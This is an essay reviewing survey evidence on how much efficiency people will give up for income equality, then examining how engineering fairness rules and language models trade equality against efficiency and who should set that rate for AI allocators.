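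The low median does not really follow from the answers. When half the money leaked, 29.6 percent favoured the transfer, 36.3 percent opposed it and 34.1 percent could not say. The transfer would have had a majority if six in ten of the undecided had supported it. The size of the leak also made surprisingly little difference to support, which fell by six percentage points as the amount reaching the poor dropped from €50 to €1.50. About 330 people answered each version, so chance could account for some of that fall.

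People who were weighing the leak should have reacted much more strongly. Since every version had a leak of at least 50 percent, we can't tell how many opponents would have rejected the tax even without a leak. The method counts those people as having a low ε, whatever their reasons. The answers do show that most Finns did not support this particular tax.

Self-interest accounts for some of the opposition. About 40 percent of the poorest tenth, who would have received the money, favoured the transfer, compared with 10 percent of the richest tenth. But most respondents would have neither gained nor lost, and only a quarter of them favoured it. On wages, people who would earn less under the more equal outcome chose it slightly more often than people who would earn more, by 62 to 56 percent.

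Views about who deserves help explain more of the gap. People who blamed the poor for their poverty were less likely to favour the transfer, even after Pirttilä and Uusitalo controlled for income, education and political views. The same belief had no statistically clear effect on answers about wages. The researchers suggest that many Finns support fair pay but not unconditional payments to people who don't work.

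They also consider whether both questions measure the same attitude, but supporting a costly transfer takes much stronger egalitarian views than supporting more equal wages. If so, nearly everyone who favoured the transfer should also have preferred the more equal wages. Only 72 percent did, compared with 63 percent of those who opposed the transfer, so the evidence for this idea is weak.

The wording may also have mattered. The loss was explicit in the transfer question, while people had to work it out for themselves in the wage question. Mentioning waste may have put people off the transfer, even though the amount of waste hardly affected their answers. In both questions, the more popular choice left Finland roughly as it was. Pirttilä and Uusitalo didn't tell people that the more equal wages resembled actual ones, but they described the alternative as a rise in income differences. A preference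 for the status quo would lower the estimate of ε from the transfer question and raise the one from the wage question.

Some people don't think an ordinary transfer reduces inequality, even when nothing leaks. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) showed 1,028 French people pairs of income distributions and asked them to compare the inequality in each. Under Atkinson's function and almost every other standard measure, inequality falls whenever money moves from a richer person to a poorer one without reversing their positions. Participants agreed in only 38 percent of cases.

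Their doubts are understandable. Suppose four people have incomes of 1, 2, 5 and 6, and one unit moves from the third person to the second. The incomes become 1, 3, 4 and 6, so the poorest person falls further behind the second, and the richest contributes nothing. Agreement rose to 62 percent when everyone at the bottom gained equally and everyone at the top paid equally. Among participants who passed all four comprehension tests, 52 percent agreed with ordinary transfers and 67 percent with transfers shared equally, so confusion explains part of the disagreement.

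Okun's transfer and the Finnish tax both move money from a whole group at the top to a whole group at the bottom, so the worry about leaving the poorest behind doesn't explain why Finns opposed the tax. Income rank also seems to matter to people, which is a more general problem for estimates of ε. Functions related to the Gini coefficient, which weight people by rank, described 70 percent of the French participants better than Atkinson functions did. Amiel and colleagues had also found that a Gini-based function usually fitted their students' answers better.

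### Real money and small changes in presentation

In *Who Should Get Money?* (2024), Capozza and Srinivasan designed an experiment to separate people's views about inequality from their views about government. They recruited 1,965 Americans in 2021 and 1,992 in 2022 to make choices affecting pairs of recipients with after-tax incomes from $8,000 to $500,000. The instructions did not mention taxes as a policy or the government's role in the transfer. In most versions the recipients were real, and the researchers promised to carry out one choice by one randomly selected participant.

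Each recipient started with $1,500. A participant might choose between moving $500 from the richer person to the poorer one without loss and taking $1,125 from the richer person to give the poorer one $875. The larger transfer takes an extra $625 and delivers an extra $375, so 40 percent of the additional money leaks. The researchers varied the amounts over four choices to find where the participant switched.

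Across all participants, ε was 0.34, which implies accepting a leak of 53 percent between Okun's families, close to his own answer. Capozza and Srinivasan write that someone with twice the income gets a weight of 0.66, but that figure is 1 minus 0.34, an approximation that works only for small differences in income. The exact weight is 2^(−0.34), or 0.79. So participants would on average take about $1.27 from the richer person to give the poorer one a dollar, rather than the $1.50 that a weight of 0.66 implies.

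About 65 percent of participants gave more weight to poorer recipients, while 35 percent gave more weight to richer ones. Republicans and people with above-median incomes favoured the poor less strongly, although Republicans still favoured them on average. The overall average combines eight versions of the experiment that produced very different results.

| Version | ε | Acceptable leakage at 9 to 1 |
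|---|---|---|
| 2021: loss to richer person, comparisons with someone on $70,000 | 0.37 | 56% |
| 2021: gains to both, comparisons with someone on $70,000 | 0.51 | 67% |
| 2021: loss to richer person, comparisons with someone on $500,000 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 2021: gains to both, comparisons with someone on $500,000 | 0.14 | 26% |
| 2022: real recipients, exact incomes | 0.53 | 69% |
| 2022: hypothetical recipients, exact incomes | 0.76 | 81% |
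| 2022: income brackets, participant has no stake | 0.07 | 14% |
| 2022: income brackets, participant may be affected | 0.46 | 64% |

In the versions with gains, the researchers included the $1,500 in the amounts on offer, so that both people appeared to receive money, but the final payments were identical. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) conjectures that leaky-bucket questions give low values of ε because people dislike seeing a loss. The results give this some support, since describing the payments as gains raised ε from 0.37 to 0.51, but with the $500,000 comparison the increase was small and could be due to chance. Even 0.51 is far below the values from choices between societies, so this kind of loss aversion probably explains only a small part of the gap.

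The design partly explains the low values in the $500,000 versions. Someone who always chose the most redistributive option would get an ε of 2.25 in the versions with the $70,000 comparison, but only 0.57 in those with the $500,000 comparison.

People with no personal stake accepted much less leakage when they saw income brackets than when they saw exact incomes, which is harder to explain. Self-interest raised ε in the bracket versions, probably because most participants had modest incomes and stood to gain from favouring poorer recipients. Capozza and Srinivasan (2025) have since planned an experiment in which 2,000 Americans make the choices twice, four weeks apart. Some participants will also have to compare the final incomes before confirming each choice, which should help show how many answers are mistakes.

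### Inequality in life satisfaction

In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) tried to measure how much priority people give the worse off, separately from how much wellbeing they think money adds. In August 2025 they asked 2,068 UK adults to value increases in another person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. They set the value of raising someone from 2 to 3 at 100 and asked how valuable each higher step would be.

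The median answer was 83 for the step from 3 to 4 and fell to 49 for the step from 9 to 10. A utilitarian would give every step 100, so the typical respondent was a moderate prioritarian. These weights could change which policy a government prefers. In Layard and Oparina's example, one policy raises 1,000 people from 2 to 3 and another raises 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second produces more total satisfaction, but with the public's weights the first scores higher, at 100,000 to 75,000.

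The answers correspond to an ε of 0.48 for life satisfaction, which is similar to the values from transfer questions about income. But this ε can't be converted directly into an acceptable income leak, because that also depends on how much satisfaction a dollar adds for each family.

About 21 percent of respondents said the questions made no sense to them. Their ε was −0.10, compared with 0.61 for people who said the questions made complete sense. Those who struggled tended to give every step the same value, so Layard and Oparina think 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality. That seems plausible, but a utilitarian would also choose equal values. Better-educated people found the task clearer, so excluding confused respondents would also give less weight to people with less schooling.

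The answers here also depended on how people were asked. In another experiment, 300 UK adults were offered gambles over life satisfaction, and the results implied much stronger aversion to inequality. Layard and Oparina calculate that if raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 4 is worth 100, raising it from 8 to 10 is worth only between about 2 and 12 in the gambles, compared with more than 50 in their own survey.

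### What the answers can settle

The income studies give the following limits for a small transfer between Okun's families.

| Study | Question | ε | Acceptable leakage at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amiel and colleagues | Transfer | 0.1 to 0.2 | 20% to 36% |
| Capozza and Srinivasan | Transfer | 0.34 | 53% |
| Pirttilä and Uusitalo | Transfer | Below 0.5, on their reading | Below 67% |
| Carlsson and colleagues | Choice between societies | 2 to 3 | 99% or more |
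| Pirttilä and Uusitalo | Choice between wage distributions | Above 3 | Above 99.8% |

These answers partly reflect real differences in how egalitarian people are. In Finland, responses to both questions helped predict people's views on progressive taxation and income support, even after the researchers controlled for political views. In the United States, the weights that participants gave to recipients predicted support for redistribution about as well as the participants' party did. But the level of ε depends so much on the question that there is little reason to treat any of these values as a person's general attitude to inequality.

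Pirttilä and Uusitalo conclude that a society probably needs different values of ε for different situations. This makes sense if people care about how incomes arise. Even if a wage agreement and a tax produced the same distribution, someone might think low-paid workers have earned a raise but people without jobs have not earned a benefit. Manski (2025) argues that economists should use welfare functions that express the variety of people's actual preferences. Such functions would describe the public better, but someone would still have to decide how to combine conflicting preferences.

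There is a democratic case for giving the public's answers some authority, since economists have no special right to choose ε for everyone else. Capozza and Srinivasan suggest that economists designing taxes use values between 0.3 and 0.6, which allow a transfer between Okun's families to lose 48 to 73 percent. Layard and Oparina likewise offer their weights for evaluating policies.

Making survey answers binding would give too much power to whoever writes the questions. Hendren estimates that US redistribution has a 43 percent leak. Americans who saw exact incomes would accept a leak that large between Okun's families, but those who saw income brackets and had no stake would not. A difference in survey design is a poor reason to change a tax. Public debate lets people hear objections and reconsider, whereas a survey may record a view they would give up after a few minutes' thought. Popular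 support doesn't make a judgment fair, particularly if that support depends on mistaken beliefs about why people are poor.

The surveys are more useful as a check on the values that governments and economists already use. An ε of 1 is higher than the average from every income-transfer study here, and the ε of zero implied by unweighted cost-benefit analysis is lower than all of them. Either value may be defensible, but an analyst who uses one should not present it as the public's view.

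## How AI systems trade equality against efficiency, and who should set the rate

Software already helps to divide network bandwidth, airport landing slots and donated organs. People are starting to use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for decisions about hiring, lending and health care. Any program that divides something scarce has an exchange rate between equality and efficiency, which is the largest loss in the total it allows for a more equal division. Its designers may state this rate explicitly, or it may only be implicit in how the program divides things.

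### Rates that engineers write down

Engineers often use a rule called alpha-fairness, which is Atkinson's function with α in place of ε. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, trace it back to him. When α is zero, the rule maximises the total, and as α grows, it approaches maximin. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) explains that α sets the largest loss to a better-off person that a one-unit gain to a worse-off person can make up for.

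Atkinson applied his function to income, but engineers apply it to whatever the system delivers, such as data speeds or years of life. So an α of 1 for bandwidth is a different judgment from an ε of 1 for income, even though the formula is the same.

Bertsimas and colleagues measure the efficiency lost to equality with the price of fairness, the share of the highest possible total that a fair division gives up. Consider a network with two links, each able to carry one unit of data. One user needs only the first link, another needs only the second, and two more need both at once. The total is highest, at 2 units, when the one-link users get a unit each and the others get nothing. With α at 1, the one-link users get half a unit each and the two-link users a quarter each, for a total of 1.5 units and a price of fairness of 25 percent. Under maximin, everyone gets a third of a unit, and the price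 of fairness is 33 percent.

In this network, each unit a two-link user gains takes one unit from each of two other people, so the leakage is 50 percent under either rule. The price of fairness is lower than the leakage because it measures the loss as a share of the total, including units that were not transferred.

Bertsimas and colleagues worked out how high the price can go when each recipient could get the same maximum amount if the others' needs were ignored. With n recipients and α at 1, it is at most

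1 − (2√n − 1) ÷ n,

which is 25 percent for four recipients and 81 percent for a hundred. Under maximin the limit for a hundred is 96 percent. These are worst cases, and *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) notes that the price may be small when recipients have similar needs.

Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that managers use such limits to choose α. The limits show how much efficiency each α could sacrifice, but not whether the sacrifice is worthwhile. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) notes that it is often unclear in advance which α suits an application. Someone still has to choose early. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) trains groups of AI agents to pursue alpha-fairness, so the designer sets the rate before the agents divide anything.

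### What language models choose for other people

Nobody specifies an α for a language model, so researchers have to infer one from its choices. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B small problems about dividing resources, most of which an earlier study had given to people. Each model answered every problem 100 times. In one problem, people chose the perfectly equal division in 32.6 percent of answers, while GPT-4o chose it once in 100 answers and the other models never did.

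The equal division was wasteful, so this result need not reflect a strong preference for efficiency. In a simpler problem from the same paper, one person values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. If the first person gets the third item, the second person gets the first item and nobody gets the remaining item, both end up with 35. Another division gives them 45 and 65, so both are worse off under the equal one. In the problem that people and GPT-4o answered so differently, it was also possible to make somebody better off than under the equal division without making anyone worse off. Turning down such an improvement can't be justified by any value of ε. The models put less weight than people on equality for its own sake, but we can't infer from this how much leakage they would accept.

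In a more revealing problem, three items and 5 units of money had to be divided among three people. The most efficient division of the items gave them values of 45, 40 and 45, so giving all the money to the second person made everyone equal with no loss of efficiency. People did this in 55.1 percent of answers, GPT-4o in 8 percent, Gemini in 2 percent, and Claude and Llama never. Anyone with even a slight preference for equality should choose this division, so when the models didn't, they either had no such preference or failed to find the answer.

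There is good evidence that the models often failed to find the equal division. Hosseini and Khanna report that the models handed out items one by one to whoever valued them most, compared numbers wrongly and misused definitions of fairness. In one problem, GPT-4o and Claude almost never proposed the equal division, but picked it more than 80 percent of the time when the researchers offered a menu of four or five divisions. Gemini and Llama still hardly ever picked it. GPT-4o had proposed it only 1 percent of the time without the menu, so no single rate of trading equality against efficiency describes both of its results.

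Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on tens of thousands of randomly generated problems. When told only to divide items fairly, the models reached 92 to 94 percent of the highest possible total benefit. The researchers also compared how much each person valued their own share with how much they valued anyone else's after its best item was removed. A score of 100 percent means that nobody would envy what was left. GPT-4o averaged 35 percent, Claude 36 and Gemini 17. A standard algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's benefits, equivalent to alpha-fairness with α = 1, scored 100 percent and reached 86 percent of the highest total.

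So the models kept an extra 6 to 8 percent of the total but gave up a lot of equality. They did this most when some people placed higher values on everything, because giving those people more then raises the total. But Cookson and colleagues had told the models to answer without any reasoning, which may have led them to use the simplest procedure. Instructions helped somewhat. GPT-4o and Gemini held to a fairness standard best when the prompt stated it as a mathematical problem and left out the word "fair", while Claude went on favouring the total.

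All the models in these two studies date from 2024. Current models are much better at mathematics and may no longer make the same errors, but they could still lean towards efficiency.

### A benchmark with a rate of its own

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 newer models on a longer task. Each model assigned a series of questions to 12 recipients, which were themselves smaller language models of varying ability. The benchmark treats being given work as a benefit, as a job would be for a person. It measures equality by one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient gets, and efficiency by correct answers relative to their cost. The score is

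(1 − Gini) × return.

Shi and colleagues chose this formula to reward a balance, and it has the same form as Sen's welfare function. It also sets an exchange rate, at which raising the equality term from 0.5 to 0.6 offsets the loss of a sixth of the return. A model that values equality less than the formula does will score badly even if it carries out its own priorities perfectly. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest combined score, but Hunyuan-TurboS had the highest return and Kimi-K2 the most equal distribution.

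| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: give each task to whoever has had the fewest | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: favour the recipients with the highest returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning), the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

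Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are utilitarian by default, but the table suggests another explanation. A capable allocator that cared only about efficiency should have achieved a return close to 122. No model got above 70, and choosing at random beat 15 of the 20 models.

An allocator that used the efficiency rule for half the tasks and the even-handed rule for the rest would have an equality term of at least 0.6 and, if both rules solve about the same share of tasks, a return of about 59. It would beat DeepSeek-V3 on both measures. By the same rough calculation, some mixture of the two rules beats every model on both, so the low scores reflect a lack of skill whatever rate one prefers. The models may have been at a disadvantage, since they saw only the last three turns of the history. The returns are also somewhat puzzling, because a rule that chose among the six recipients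 with the highest returns earned less than the even-handed rule.

The models' choices were easy to shift. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to a one-sentence explanation, its equality term fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening models with penalties for inequality raised the term by 0.08 on average and lowered returns.

### Models with a stake in the outcome

Models look more egalitarian when they split money with someone else. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, tested models that anyone can download on a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a pot of money and the other has no say. Most offered close to half, but Gemma 3 offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

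The researchers assumed that a player who gives away a share p, up to half, gets

(1 − p) − g(1 − 2p),

where g measures the dislike of having more than the other player. If g is above one half, an even split is best. Otherwise the player should keep everything. Cook and colleagues cite a human average of about 0.42. Apart from Maverick, the models for which they could estimate g ranged from about 1.5 to 3.7.

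These results are compatible with models favouring efficiency, because the dictator game has no leak. The pot is the same size however the player divides it, so an even split doesn't show that a model would give up any of the total for equality.

The generosity also depended on the role. Llama 4 Scout offered about 45 percent as the player but recommended about 1 percent when advising the player. When the researchers recast the game as a currency trade, both Llama 4 models offered nothing. Few people think a trader owes a bank a discount, so this shift is less damning than it seems. The models' written reasoning also referred to published research on such games, so some of them may have been reproducing accounts of human behaviour from their training data. Even Gemma's selfishness may depend on the test. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reported the equivalent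 of g for a Gemma model as 0.54, just enough for an even split.

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, asked models whether they would accept a share of some treasure, and compared their answers with those of 150 people. Models almost always accepted a share if nobody else's looked better to them. When a share met only weaker standards of fairness, people accepted it about half the time, most models much less often, and the most advanced reasoning models almost never. Exact fairness is often impossible with items that cannot be split, so a model this strict could reject a compromise that the people it represents would accept.

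Training does not easily fix the mismatch. Han and colleagues trained two models further on the human answers. One learned to give the most common answer without distinguishing better from worse divisions, and the other became much less accurate on some questions. The researchers blame the small amount of data. Training a model to have a single chosen preference seems easier. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) trained a model to match target levels of risk aversion, and it came very close. Risk aversion differs from inequality aversion, but the result suggests that a developer could give a model an ε, though the developer would still need to know which value to use.

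### A relief budget

Suppose a relief agency asks an AI system how to spend $100,000. The agency can help either 1,000 households in a town, each with an income of $2,000 a year, or 1,000 households in the hills, each with an income of $500. All the money would reach the town, giving each household $100. Transport to the hills would use up 60 percent, leaving $40 for each household there.

With ε at 0.4, a dollar is worth about 1.74 times as much in the hills as in the town. But only 40 cents of each dollar reaches the hills, so a dollar sent there does as much good as about 70 cents sent to the town, and the system should recommend the town. With ε at 1, a dollar is worth four times as much in the hills, so a dollar sent there does as much good as $1.60 sent to the town, and the system should recommend the hills. The recommendation switches at an ε of about 0.66. Splitting the budget doesn't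 help at either value, because the last dollar does more good in the same place as the first.

| Source of the rate | ε | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted cost-benefit analysis | 0 | Town |
| American survey, average | 0.34 | Town |
| Okun's own answer | 0.42 | Town |
| American survey, exact incomes and hypothetical recipients | 0.76 | Hills |
| British Treasury, lowest value cited for discounting | 1.0 | Hills |
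| OMB's 2023 draft | 1.4 | Hills |
| Maximin | No limit | Hills |

### Who should set the rate

The agency itself is the obvious candidate to set the rate. It answers to its donors and knows what it promised them, and a system that overrode its priorities would be making a decision nobody had authorised it to make. But agencies rarely state a rate. An instruction to "be fair" leaves the choice to the model, and Cookson and colleagues' results suggest that the model may then mostly maximise the total. The families in the hills also had no say in the instruction. An operator's authority over its own money is a good reason to follow its rate, but a weaker one when the system is dividing public resources.

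Using the public's answers would give those families' fellow citizens a say, but people's answers are unstable, and following the two American survey results in the table would send the money to different places. Han and colleagues add that a single model applying one answer cannot represent a population whose members disagree.

Officially adopted weights are public, and voters can remove the people who chose them. Such weights make sense for a government department's own systems. They have less authority over a charity working abroad, and they can change quickly, as the withdrawal of OMB's weights showed. Officials also chose many of them for other purposes, such as discounting future benefits.

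People could also choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2023, in five experiments with about 2,500 people. Participants played a game in which an AI assistant could either help the group produce the most overall or help whoever was worst off. People who did not know their position chose to help the worst off more often than people who did, and they were more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position. Attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference. The veil is a good way to keep self-interest out of the decision. But choosing between two principles doesn't determine how much efficiency to give up for equality, and a rule of always helping the worst off would send them the budget even if 99 percent of it leaked.

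The system could also have no rate of its own. It would show the agency that $100,000 can reach the town or $40,000 can reach much poorer people in the hills, and that the better choice depends on whether a dollar is worth more than about two and a half times as much in the hills. This leaves the judgment with an accountable body, as Acland and Greenberg recommend for equity weights. It takes time, though, and can't work for a system making thousands of small allocations an hour. The presentation may also sway the agency's choice, since whoever lists the options decides which to leave out.

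For a large, one-off decision like this one, showing the options is the best of these choices. For routine decisions, the accountable body should set a rate in advance, publish it and check the divisions it produces. Surveys and veil-of-ignorance experiments can inform the rate, but it should be chosen by people who have to defend it.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published guidance sets a rate for trading equality against efficiency. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to treat contested political questions even-handedly and generally not to volunteer its own opinions on them. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells models to describe significant views fairly and not to pursue an agenda, and lets developers and users change many defaults.

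This reticence works well when a user asks what to think about redistribution, but it is not enough when a model has to divide a budget, because sending the money to either place favours some values of ε over others. A model without instructions can still request a rate from the agency, or recommend the town and add that anyone with an ε above 0.67 should choose the hills.
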